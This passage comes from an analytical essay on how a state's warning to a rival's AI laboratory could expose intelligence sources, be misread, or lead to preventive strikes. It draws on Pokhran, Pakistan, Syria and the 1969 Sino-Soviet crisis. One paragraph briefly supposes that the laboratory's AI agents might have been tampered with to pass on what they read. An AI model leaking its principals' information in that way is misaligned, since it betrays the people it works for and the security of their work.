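Under Green and Long's two conditions, a sender can reveal satellite photographs fairly freely, because it has other satellites and the recipient cannot move a data centre out of sight. The sender should be very reluctant to reveal a well-placed employee, because that person may have taken years to recruit and the laboratory could dismiss them at once. A recipient should therefore expect the evidence in a warning to come from the sender's more replaceable sources. If the ambassador had shown the Americans only a photograph, they could not have concluded that Beijing had no spy.

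### The photograph of Pokhran

The United States faced this dilemma in December 1995. India had exploded only one nuclear device, in 1974, at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. In late November 1995, Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao ordered preparations for a second test, set for 19 December, according to an extract on Scroll.in from Vinay Sitapati's biography of Rao.

American satellites photographed the site, but the analysts who studied the pictures were unsure what they showed. Burr (2013) published some of their e-mails, which the State Department had declassified. The analysts were tracking cables that might have connected a nuclear device to measuring instruments. On 13 December a thick cable seemed to have become two smaller ones. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle, and an analyst described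 the picture as "clear as mud". At another drilling site, the analysts saw busy trucks and people, and what looked like a satellite television truck.

On 10 December the State Department nevertheless instructed its embassy in New Delhi to express "grave concerns". Within days the ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed satellite imagery to Rao's principal secretary, A. N. Varma, and warned him that a test would backfire on India. In Sitapati's account, Varma said he had no idea what Wisner was talking about and asked to keep the imagery to show to the scientists, but Wisner refused. He had good reason, since the scientists knew what had been on the ground and could have worked out from the imagery how much the satellite had missed.

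American officials also wanted to keep the warning private. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, reports that they thought publicity would make it very difficult for Rao to back down. The *New York Times* published the story on 15 December. Indian newspapers urged Rao to resist American pressure and told him a test would make him a national hero. Some Indian journalists and politicians were convinced that Washington had planted the story, but Burr says the reporter had followed up a lead from an expert outside the government.

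The accounts disagree about whether Wisner showed the photograph before or after the story appeared. Sitapati puts the meeting a few days after it. American talking points dated 15 December describe Wisner's warning, which suggests he delivered at least one version earlier. If the story came first, the Indians already knew that satellites had detected the preparations, and Wisner revealed only the details.

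India did not test. On 19 December its foreign minister denied that it had planned to. President Clinton then telephoned Rao, who told him that there was "right now no plan to explode" but that India was ready and had the capability. A few days later, according to Sitapati, Rao ordered the bomb removed from its shaft.

### Whether the warning stopped the test

*U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), written for the US Congress, reports that many observers credited the American protest with stopping the test. Fair also judges that the pressure worked. But American officials had not been sure there was a decision to reverse. In their talking points of 15 December, they said they did not believe Rao had decided to test. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorizing one.

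Sitapati objects that American pressure cannot fully explain Rao's behaviour, because Rao considered testing again in April 1996, when the threat of sanctions was much the same. But the benefits of testing had changed by then. A member of India's secret nuclear committee told Sitapati that the hydrogen bomb was not ready until around March. Rao could reasonably have thought that testing ordinary atomic bombs in December did not justify risking sanctions, but that a fuller set of tests in the spring did. He gave up the April plan after losing an election. On this view, the warning succeeded only in postponing the test. One piece of evidence for this is a secret letter Rao received on 25 December, which advised him to wait four weeks to keep the Americans at bay and then carry out two or three tests by early February.

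The journalist Shekhar Gupta, who questioned Rao about the episode several times, has a stranger theory. In ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary*, he suggests that Rao never meant to test in 1995 and staged the preparations so that the Americans would see them. Rao could then appear to give in to pressure, and Washington would become complacent while his scientists finished the hydrogen bomb. In another column republished by ThePrint, he points out that India hid its preparations in both 1974 and 1998, and asks how it could have been caught in 1995 unless it wanted to be.

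Gupta admits that he is guessing. India hid its preparations better in 1998, but this is weak evidence for his theory because the improvement came partly from what India had learned in 1995. Still, nobody can rule the theory out, since Rao refused to explain himself and died in 2004. If it is right, Wisner's photograph showed only what Rao wanted the Americans to see. A laboratory could try the same trick by letting a rival discover a project the laboratory already planned to cancel, then asking for something in return for stopping it.

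### What India learned from it

The American warning fairly clearly helped India hide its next preparations. Clark (2021) says in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that it gave the Indians an excellent understanding of the signs American analysts looked for. In 1998 crews at Pokhran worked at night and returned their heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They put netting over the shafts, and sand and local plants over the cables, which had puzzled the Americans in 1995. Scientists travelled in small groups under false identities and wore army fatigues at the site, so that in photographs they would look like soldiers maintaining the range.

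India also hid the plan from people who might talk, even senior cabinet ministers. It prepared to test a small anti-aircraft missile at the Chandipur missile range, on the other side of the country, but brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of the much larger Agni ballistic missile. American satellites reportedly concentrated on Chandipur and took few or no pictures of Pokhran.

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices there. Strobe Talbott, then the US deputy secretary of state, recalls in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004) that the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau learned of the tests from her deputy, who had seen the news on CNN. When Talbott telephoned the deputy director of central intelligence for details, the deputy director had not yet heard about the tests.

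This failure had other causes besides the 1995 warning. Best, writing three months after the tests, said only that the protest "may have" given India insight into American methods. He also reported that American agencies had watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and that an official review found they were collecting far more images than they could examine. American analysts did not expect a test, even though the party that won the 1998 election had promised in its manifesto to introduce nuclear weapons. According to Burr, the satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had analysed them in time.

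If the warning did stop the test in 1995, it delayed Indian testing by about twenty-nine months. But it also left American officials with nothing specific to object to when India prepared again. In April 1998 the American ambassador to the United Nations told Indian leaders in New Delhi that Washington opposed testing. They replied that they were unlikely to do anything hasty, but India tested less than four weeks later.

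Many Indians looked for a traitor who had told Washington about the planned 1995 nuclear test, although a satellite photograph requires no informant. Gupta describes a 1997 newspaper article that accused India's ambassador in Washington of spying. It appeared on the day he was to accompany his prime minister to a meeting with Clinton. In 2006 a former foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, produced a letter that he said an American diplomat had written in 1995. According to Dawn, it attributed the nuclear information to a "senior person" with "direct access" to Rao. Members of India's upper house debated the allegation (Rajya Sabha, 2006), and a television channel named a former head of defence research who had moved to an American university. Gupta dismisses the suspicions about both men and notes that later governments continued to trust the ambassador. But in 2025 a member of parliament from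 the governing party was still claiming that a leak to Washington had stopped the test, according to India Together's *Congress aborted 1995 nuclear test under US pressure, says Nishikant Dubey* (2025).

These suspicions were not irrational, since a government that has both a spy and a photograph will show the photograph. A sender therefore cannot prevent a hunt for a spy just by choosing evidence that could have been obtained without one.

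### Walters and General Zia

In July 1982 the Reagan administration sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of central intelligence, to warn Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, without showing him its evidence. In *My First Meeting with President Zia*, Walters (1982) reported telling Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible" intelligence that people acting for Pakistan had sent designs for nuclear weapon parts to purchasing agents in several countries. Walters, who didn't want to debate the evidence, said that American law required the administration to inform Congress, and that a weapons programme would destroy any chance of Congress approving billions of dollars in aid.

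Zia's finance minister, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, asked how Pakistan could be sure the intelligence was incontrovertible. Walters answered that it came from several sources in several countries. Ishaq Khan questioned whether that made it any better, and said the accused surely had a right to see some of it. *My Final Meeting with President Zia* (Walters, 1982) describes their meeting the next evening. Zia said the information must be right because President Reagan would not otherwise have sent an envoy, and then said it must be a fabrication. His side asked Walters to name the company involved and to tell them who in "Munir's outfit" was responsible. Munir Khan, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, was at the meeting.

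An innocent government would ask these questions to find out which of its officials had disobeyed, and a guilty one to find out who had been careless or had talked. The cable does not show which Zia wanted to know, and Walters himself had suggested the innocent explanation by mentioning "zealous subordinates". Either way, an answer would have helped Pakistan find the leak.

Walters gave no answer, but Zia now knew that the United States could watch Pakistani purchasing in a way he had not suspected. Walters thought this would "certainly have an inhibiting effect", but such an effect is hard to find. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* shows that Pakistan kept trying to buy the equipment. In October Walters returned to warn Zia that American aid was in "grave jeopardy", and this time he showed him drawings of weapon designs that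 American intelligence had obtained. Zia said Pakistan's enemies had invented the evidence. In November the secretary of state told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises.

Pakistan had good reason to doubt that Washington would cut off aid, because Washington needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The two missions are therefore weak evidence of whether better intelligence would have persuaded Zia, but they are more useful for showing what happens to a source after a sender reveals it. Unlike at Pokhran, the United States could still see a good deal of Pakistan's activity. It detected more purchasing after July, and in 1986 the head of the American arms control agency could still report that Pakistan was enriching uranium beyond the agreed limit.

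Green and Long's conditions help explain the difference. The Americans had several sources, so they could risk losing one. Pakistan also had to buy equipment from foreign companies and could not hide those purchases from everyone who dealt with the companies, while India could cover its own cables with sand. A laboratory that buys large numbers of advanced chips abroad can't fully hide those purchases either, but it can more easily hide the research it does on the chips, as India hid its cables.

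### Who could have known

An American investigator tracing the ambassador's information would worry least about the name of the data centre. Satellites can photograph a building that size, and power companies and chip suppliers know a good deal about it. Laboratories also publish much about their own work. If the ambassador had said that AI agents were doing about three days of work for every day worked by the research staff, the Americans would have concluded that he had read OpenAI's September report. The laboratory could do little to hide such facts and would have little reason to question its staff about them.

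Some facts, such as a model's code name or the planned date of a training run, are secret from outsiders but known to thousands of employees. A warning that mentioned one would suggest a talkative employee, a former employee or a hacked laptop. None of these would be surprising. Arnold calls security "shockingly lax" even at the biggest Western laboratories, and thinks China has benefited from it. The laboratory that received the warning would probably restrict access to its project, as OpenAI did for a different reason when it moved work on its Astra model to more secure environments in August 2026.

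The laboratory would find the leak much harder to trace. With thousands of possible suspects and no good way to narrow them down, managers might focus on employees with Chinese citizenship or relatives in China, whether or not there was evidence against them. Some of those employees would leave and others would stop sharing their work, which would damage the laboratory even if there had never been a spy.

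The warning could be a ploy to make the laboratory believe it has been penetrated. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal some of its capabilities so that competitors spend money defending themselves against something they only partly understand. If Beijing wanted to slow the laboratory down, it could mention a detail it had learned from a satellite or a careless conference talk and leave the Americans to search for a traitor.

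October is the most awkward detail on the sheet, because few people may have known when the laboratory handed the design work to its AI systems. Suppose 2,000 people knew which data centre the project used, 300 knew what the work was and 40 knew when it had started, but only 15 knew all three. By mentioning all three facts, the ambassador would have reduced the list of suspects from 2,000 to 15. However, all 15 could be innocent if Beijing assembled the facts from different sources, perhaps by noticing a change in the site's electricity use in October.

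The investigator would probably look at the 15 anyway, because failing to find a real spy would be worse than offending a few loyal researchers. He could suspend their access, or give each of them a slightly different date for the next stage of the work and see which date Beijing repeated. He would also have to check the laboratory's AI agents, which now do much of its research and could pass on what they read if someone had tampered with them. If he feared that the intruder had altered the model too, the laboratory might stop training while it checked. Beijing would get a pause only until the check was finished, and the laboratory would then restart with better security.

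Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because the leading firms work closely with the state and the authorities face fewer limits on domestic surveillance. If an American envoy mentioned when a secret Chinese project had begun, that would therefore reveal a more serious breach than the same detail about a Western project, and the search that followed could be harsher. The envoy would have less need of a spy to learn some technical details, since Chinese firms release many of their models openly.

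American officials, on the other hand, should already suspect that Beijing can see what their laboratories are doing. They would be more surprised that Beijing was willing to reveal this through the ambassador's visit.

A sender that wants to protect its sources will talk about buildings, power and chips. This evidence does little to support the accusation, because a building full of chips looks much the same whether people or AIs are directing the research inside. The best proof that AIs were directing it would be the laboratory's internal records, which are also the evidence most likely to give away a source. The dilemma is therefore worse for AI projects than it was for India's nuclear test preparations, which left trucks and cables in the desert.

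One partial solution is to show the evidence to very few people. Walters considered giving "sanitized parts" of the American evidence to Zia alone. Fewer people could then have compared it with what they knew, but Zia had the most reason to look for the source. The sender could also cite the laboratory's publications to support what it learned from a spy. The ambassador might have quoted the laboratory's own reports on automated research without mentioning October. The Americans would then have had no reason to look for a spy, but they might also have thought that Beijing knew only what was in the reports.

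### Fishing and mistakes

The ambassador's warning might also be an attempt to get information. If Beijing suspected that something had changed at the laboratory but wasn't sure, it could make a vague accusation and watch the response. Staff might move equipment, the site's power use might suddenly fall, or American officials might angrily deny one part of the accusation and ignore another.

The Americans learned something this way in 1995, whether or not they intended to. Their analysts could not agree on what the cables at Pokhran were for, but after the warning Rao told Clinton that India was ready and able to test. Fair, citing the historian George Perkovich, says American officials also took the foreign minister's denial as a sign that India had decided not to test, because India would expect satellites to catch any further activity and show that the denial was false.

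A careful recipient would try to respond in the same way whether or not the accusation was true. Varma's claim that he had no idea what Wisner was talking about revealed very little. An AI laboratory would similarly have to avoid sudden changes that outsiders could see, since a drop in activity at its data centre the day after the ambassador's visit would confirm the accusation. This would be difficult if the laboratory also wanted to comply.

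A mistaken accusation reveals gaps in the accuser's intelligence. Suppose the ambassador had named a data centre in Texas when the laboratory was doing the work in Ohio. The Americans would learn that Beijing knew about the project but not where it was, and they would have good reason to keep the work in Ohio and let Beijing go on watching Texas. They might also doubt the parts of the warning that were true. A government that knows it may be wrong will therefore be tempted to stay vague, which makes its warning look more like an attempt to fish for information.

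Arnold's argument suggests that such mistakes would be common. He thinks governments that watch chips, computing power and data centres can miss progress that comes from better algorithms, new designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, built with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Senior American officials said they were surprised. The opposite error is just as possible. In Arnold's example, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

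A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it in time. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites, so a rival has many places to watch. Governments may spread false information to make their projects look less advanced than they are. A warning based on outside observation could easily accuse the wrong laboratory or come months too late.

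Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this danger exists in any race to superintelligence and is not specific to MAIM. They argue that without some form of deterrence, frightened states would still misjudge one another and might attack early. They also expect MAIM to lead to inspections, which would make each side's projects easier for the other to see.

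They are probably right that abandoning MAIM would not help anyone see into a rival's laboratory. But the ambassador has to deliver his warning before the inspections exist, when neither government can check its suspicions openly. If inspectors were already visiting the data centre, he could cite their findings, and the Americans would not need to ask how Beijing knew. Until then, the Americans can't easily confirm that he is right without helping his spies, or prove him wrong without showing him what the laboratory is doing.

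The Americans would have the most trouble explaining an accurate detail that only a few insiders knew. By Green and Long's reasoning, Beijing should protect the source of such a detail unless it has another source or already expects to lose this one. If neither seemed likely, the Americans would have to consider that Beijing no longer expected to need the source.

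## Reading the warning as the last step before an attack

If Beijing planned to wreck the data centre next month, it would lose little by revealing how it had learned about October, because there would soon be little at the site to spy on. An American official who reasoned this way would wonder what was due to happen when the thirty-day deadline ran out.

The official could be dealing with a sender that will attack only if the work continues, or with one that has already decided to attack. A sender that has already decided may still deliver a warning so that it can say afterwards that it tried diplomacy, or because its allies insisted on a last attempt before giving their support. It may also want to see how the Americans react to the warning, as a guide to how they would respond to the attack.

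Austria-Hungary was a sender of the second kind in July 1914. Its ministers agreed to present Serbia with demands so severe that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them. Its envoy delivered them on 23 July with a forty-eight-hour deadline. Serbia accepted most of the demands, but the envoy left Belgrade within an hour of receiving the reply, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

A sender that hopes for compliance has reason to ask for something achievable, explain what proof it would accept and promise that a recipient who complies will be safe. A sender that has decided to attack can leave all this out. The ambassador's sheet contains evidence for both readings. It asked the Americans to show that the work had stopped and gave them thirty days, which is a long time to give an enemy if the attack is certain. But it did not say what proof would be enough or promise them safety.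 The ambassador may not know which kind of sender he represents. The diplomats who drafted the warning could hope that it works while the officers planning the sabotage regard it as a formality.

### What a warning costs an attacker

A state that meant to attack would lose some of the advantage of surprise by warning the target first. How much it would lose depends on the attack. Suppose the sender values stopping the project at 100, puts its losses from an attack at 40, and has an 80% chance of success if it attacks unannounced. Attacking without warning is then worth 40 on average. If a warned target can cut the chance of success to 50%, an attack after a refusal is worth only 10. The sender still does better to warn first if the target would comply more than one time in three. If the warning cuts the chance of success only to 75%, the sender should warn first whenever the target would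 comply more than about one time in thirteen.

When surprise matters a great deal, giving a warning can remove a serious sender's reason to attack, which turns the threat into a bluff. If the attack costs 60 instead of 40, it is worth 20 on average without a warning, but a warning that cuts the chance of success to 50% turns that into an average loss of 10. A recipient who worked this out could ignore the deadline.

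The American and Israeli governments disagreed over a choice of this kind in 2007. That spring, Israel showed the Bush administration photographs taken inside an almost finished nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked the United States to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor, but they had found no plant for separating plutonium from its fuel and had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), George W. Bush recalls worrying about the reaction if he bombed a country without warning or public justification. In July he told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force, in which the United States would expose the reactor and demand that Syria give it up.

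Olmert would not accept this. Elliott Abrams, then one of Bush's deputy national security advisers, describes the Israeli objections in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013). Once President Bashar al-Assad knew that others had discovered the reactor, he could protect it, perhaps by putting civilians beside it. International inspectors and diplomats might then argue for months. Meanwhile the reactor could start operating, and bombing it then might spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September without warning. Israel said nothing about the raid in public, which made it easier for Assad not to retaliate, and did not officially admit it until 2018.

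This episode is good evidence for the American official's view that attackers don't warn, since the government that wanted to warn was not the one that attacked. But Bush did not see a warning as a substitute for force, and his plan would have produced the same kind of conditional threat that the ambassador delivered. The two governments also had different reasons to value surprise. Israel had one building to destroy and a short time to do it. The United States was less certain of the danger, could attack later with much larger forces and cared more about how an attack would look.

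A warning also came before a recent attack. In March 2025 President Trump sent Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a letter proposing a nuclear agreement, and American officials said he had set a two-month limit on negotiations. Talks began in April, and Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, just over sixty days later. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, but American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites within three days. A recipient that remembers this will take a deadline seriously and will not assume that it is safe before the deadline expires.

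How much a warning would hamper an attack on an AI project depends on the means of attack. A saboteur would probably lose any hidden access to the laboratory's network soon after the warning, but a missile strike requires no such access, and the laboratory cannot move a data centre in thirty days. It could copy its trained model to another site much faster, so an announced strike would destroy computing power but probably not the model, which is a poor result for a sender that fears what the model can already do. If the Americans believed that Beijing was planning covert sabotage, the visit should make them doubt it a little, but it would be much weaker evidence against a plan to attack the building openly.

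### The Soviet hints of 1969

In 1969 China received hints about an attack on its nuclear sites, and at first did not believe them. Michael Gerson reconstructs the crisis in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, killing about thirty. A larger battle followed on 15 March. The Soviet government wanted China to negotiate over the border, and on 21 March its premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, but the Chinese operator refused to connect him. Meanwhile, Soviet radio broadcasts to China emphasised the power of Soviet missiles.

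Beijing dismissed these threats. Mao Zedong had long argued that nuclear weapons could not defeat a country as large and populous as China, and the broadcasts sounded like the propaganda that the two countries had exchanged for years. For months China avoided the negotiations that Moscow wanted.

On 13 August Soviet troops destroyed a Chinese border unit in Xinjiang, where China tested its nuclear weapons. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. Moscow had also been sounding out its communist allies. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, told a group of American journalists about these approaches, and the press reported them the next day.

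Gerson argues that this disclosure is what made the nuclear threat credible in Beijing. A government that only wants to frighten its rival can threaten it directly, so one that asks third parties how they would react seems to be working through the consequences of a real attack. The enquiries were also private, as far as China could tell, so they did not appear to be intended for Chinese listeners.

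The dates suggest that the disclosure was not the only cause. On 28 August the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee ordered the border provinces to prepare for war. The first American newspaper reports were then only hours old, having appeared that morning in Washington, when it was already evening in Beijing. Chinese leaders may have learned of the Soviet enquiries earlier from another source, but the defeat in Xinjiang two weeks before the order had probably already alarmed them.

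Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and they agreed to reopen talks on the border. Chinese leaders still feared an attack. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, suggested in a London newspaper that Moscow might strike the Chinese test site at Lop Nor. Chinese leaders also remembered that the Soviet Union had held talks with Czechoslovakia less than three weeks before invading it in August 1968. They suspected the new talks were a cover for a surprise attack.

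China's leaders first expected the Soviet attack on 1 October, China's national day, and then around 20 October, when Soviet negotiators were due in Beijing. In mid-October Mao left the capital for Wuhan, and his defence minister, Lin Biao, went to Suzhou. On 18 October Lin's headquarters put the armed forces on full alert. About 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 ships left their usual bases, and the alert included China's small nuclear missile force. The talks opened on 20 October as planned, and no attack came.

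Historians still do not know how seriously the Soviet leadership considered a strike. The enquiries could have been genuine, or Moscow could have meant them to reach Beijing. Either way, they helped persuade China to negotiate. They did not stop its nuclear programme, and China tested two more nuclear devices in the last ten days of September.

The ambassador's warning is more like the Soviet broadcasts than Davydov's question, because it came straight from the government that wanted the Americans to be afraid. Washington would probably be more alarmed if the Pakistani government mentioned that Chinese diplomats had been asking how it would respond to an attack on an American data centre. But Beijing could make such an enquiry intending it to leak. The American official would need to ask whether Beijing had risked or given up anything by making the enquiry, and whether the Chinese armed forces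 were also behaving differently.

### When a state might attack to stop an AI project

The Soviet Union knew what Chinese nuclear weapons could do, whereas a government considering an attack on an AI project has to act on a prediction about a technology that nobody has built. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines the beliefs that could lead a government to attack. Its framework also appears in a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An attack is more likely if leaders think that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and even more likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

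Each of these beliefs makes waiting look worse. A leader who expects a rival to gain only a modest advantage can live with it. If the advantage will be large but slow to arrive, the leader can build up forces or find allies. If it will arrive fast but soon fade, copying the rival is safer than fighting it. An attack starts to look reasonable only to a leader who expects the advantage to be large, fast and lasting, and who thinks the attack would work.

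According to the RAND study, uncertainty could prompt leaders to attack because they cannot rule out a disaster, or to hold back because they do not want to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The newsletter Import AI points out that the policymakers who believe AI may become very powerful are the ones most likely to consider an attack. Telling them how powerful it may become could therefore make an attack more likely, even though it seems obviously right to do so.

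Chinese leaders do not seem to hold these beliefs at present. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. An American official could therefore doubt that Beijing would attack over one data centre. But unless the warning is a ploy, a government that demands a halt because AIs have begun to design their own successors appears to believe in the sort of sudden change that RAND considers dangerous.

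A Chinese official assessing an American warning would find these beliefs much more common in the United States. American laboratories openly say they are trying to build AGI, and many American strategists write as though the first country to get it could keep its lead. By RAND's reasoning, that makes an American threat of attack somewhat easier to believe than a Chinese one, although a country that thinks it is comfortably ahead has less to fear from its rival.

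Exercises give some idea of how officials would act on such beliefs. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes a programme of hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and others. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a version in which a simulated national security adviser leads the players through an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. The players have to decide what the crisis means and how the United States should respond. In the scenario called Two Moonshots, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an important advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This matches the RAND study's reasoning, but the players were Americans discussing American options, and no mistake they made could start a war. Such a game is better at showing which arguments persuade people than how often a president would accept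 them.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race mathematically, as a series of games in which each country chooses between developing its own AI and interfering with its rival's. Mutual sabotage is an equilibrium in the model, so neither country can improve its position by stopping while the other continues. Adding the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Adding risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, can create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on the payoffs assigned to each outcome, but the model helps separate two beliefs that the ambassador's warning mixes together. If both governments think only about who wins, sabotage is the natural course, while a shared fear of the technology gives them a reason to avoid it.

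### An exercise that became a call for bombing

In August 2026, a CNAS report advised Washington to hold an exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI effort. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that conventional weapons can destroy data centres. Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French technology site Developpez put that judgment at the top of *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

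Stokes discussed the report at an online event on 3 September, according to SETN's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026), a Taiwanese news article that presented him as urging Washington to prepare for "extreme" measures. He said that government agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This is more serious than a discussion among academics, but he was still proposing planning rather than an attack.

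The distinction had largely disappeared from the headlines within a week. Wilkins's headline said it was time to "consider" military strikes. By 11 September, TechRadar had published Collins (2026) under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which attributed this advice to Stokes. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, recast the planning exercise as a proposal to strike, though it added that no incident had occurred.

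Chinese readers received a similar version. On 4 September the news site China.com published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose title means roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". "Utterly reckless" probably echoes William Hartung, an American arms analyst who had called such strikes the height of recklessness. The article's summary, which was more accurate than its title, said that CNAS had openly discussed strikes among other extreme measures.

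Chinese intelligence officers know that a think tank does not speak for the president, but also that American administrations often recruit from think tanks. The report appeared a few weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington to discuss AI and other subjects, so senior officials had a particular reason to pay attention.

The recommended exercise could have a greater effect than the report. If the Pentagon ran it and someone leaked the list of participating agencies, Beijing would learn that American officials had been studying which Chinese facilities to attack and how Beijing might respond. In 1969 China took the Soviet threat seriously when it learned that Moscow was asking such questions. Yet a government that never ran such an exercise would be less likely to notice how easily its own warning could start a war. Washington could make the exercise less alarming by including the diplomatic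 options that Stokes lists and by telling Beijing in advance that it studies many contingencies, but Beijing would still have trouble distinguishing a routine study from a real plan.

### Data centres that have already come under attack

The same articles mention that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in March 2026, during its war with the United States. The attacks happened, although "bombed" is a loose word for some of them. Amazon reported that drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a drone damaged a third site by striking close to it. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Amazon advised its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

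A state at war was therefore willing to attack commercial data centres owned by an American company, and fairly cheap weapons put them out of service. This weakens the argument that such buildings are too obviously civilian for any government to attack. It also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are fragile.

The attacks are much weaker evidence that China would strike a data centre in Texas. Iran was adding targets to a war it was already fighting with the United States, whereas a Chinese attack on American soil would start a war between nuclear powers. Iran was also not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, and the sites sold ordinary computing services to businesses and governments. They were in small countries without nuclear weapons, within easy reach of Iranian drones. Amazon's advice to its customers also shows that much of the work can continue elsewhere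 after a physical attack on computing.

### How expecting an attack can cause one

If the Americans conclude that an attack is likely, they might strike first, perhaps by disabling the computers that Chinese hackers would use or by sabotaging Chinese AI projects. This would be a pre-emptive attack rather than a preventive one, because the Americans would expect to be attacked very soon.

Whether striking first makes sense depends on how much worse it is to be struck. Suppose the United States would lose 100 units in a war that China starts, 60 in a war it starts itself, and nothing in peace. It does better to strike first if it puts the chance of a Chinese attack above 60%. Chinese planners can make the same calculation. If they think the warning has raised the American estimate close to 60%, they have more reason to attack at once, and American officials who realise this will raise their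 estimate again. Two governments that would both prefer peace can therefore go to war because each expects the other to attack out of fear. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

This can happen even if both sides are wrong about AI. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), stresses the difference between strategic reality and what leaders believe about it. James Fearon argues in the same volume that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and keep critical systems off networks, and nobody could fully rehearse the attack. If Fearon is right, the worst fear behind MAIM is exaggerated. But Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state could still feel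 compelled to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Defensive measures can also look like preparations for attack. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines and expected this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was deeply alarmed because it thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch combat operations and harder to hit.

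When China dispersed nearly a million soldiers and put its missiles on alert in 1969, Soviet officers could have concluded that it was planning an attack and preparing for the retaliation. The Americans would be doing many similar things in the thirty days after the ambassador's visit. The laboratory might move its most important work to another site, and the military might protect the data centre's power supply. Government hackers would look for Chinese intruders, which could involve entering the foreign networks the intruders came from. Each step makes sense as a defence, but Chinese officials who saw all of them could conclude that Washington was planning an attack too.

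Mazarr thinks MAIM would make this kind of misjudgment a permanent danger. He doubts that either country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and he sees no obvious point in AI development at which an attack would be justified. Each side would have to watch the other for ambiguous signs of that point, in what he and two RAND colleagues called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also noted that a country could try to reach superintelligence before its rival attacked. The doubt about feasibility somewhat conflicts with the warning about instability, since a threat that nobody can carry out should not make either side rush to act. Both criticisms can hold if leaders overestimate the threat, or if they are willing to start with a smaller attack that they can carry out.

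### Riding out an attack instead

One way to weaken a country's incentive to strike first is to reduce the damage it would suffer if its rival struck first. In the example above, suppose the United States spread its AI computing across more sites and kept enough spare capacity that a Chinese first strike would cost it 65 instead of 100. Striking first would then be the better choice only if the United States put the chance of a Chinese attack above about 92%. American leaders who were 70% sure that an attack was coming would do better to wait and find out whether they were wrong.

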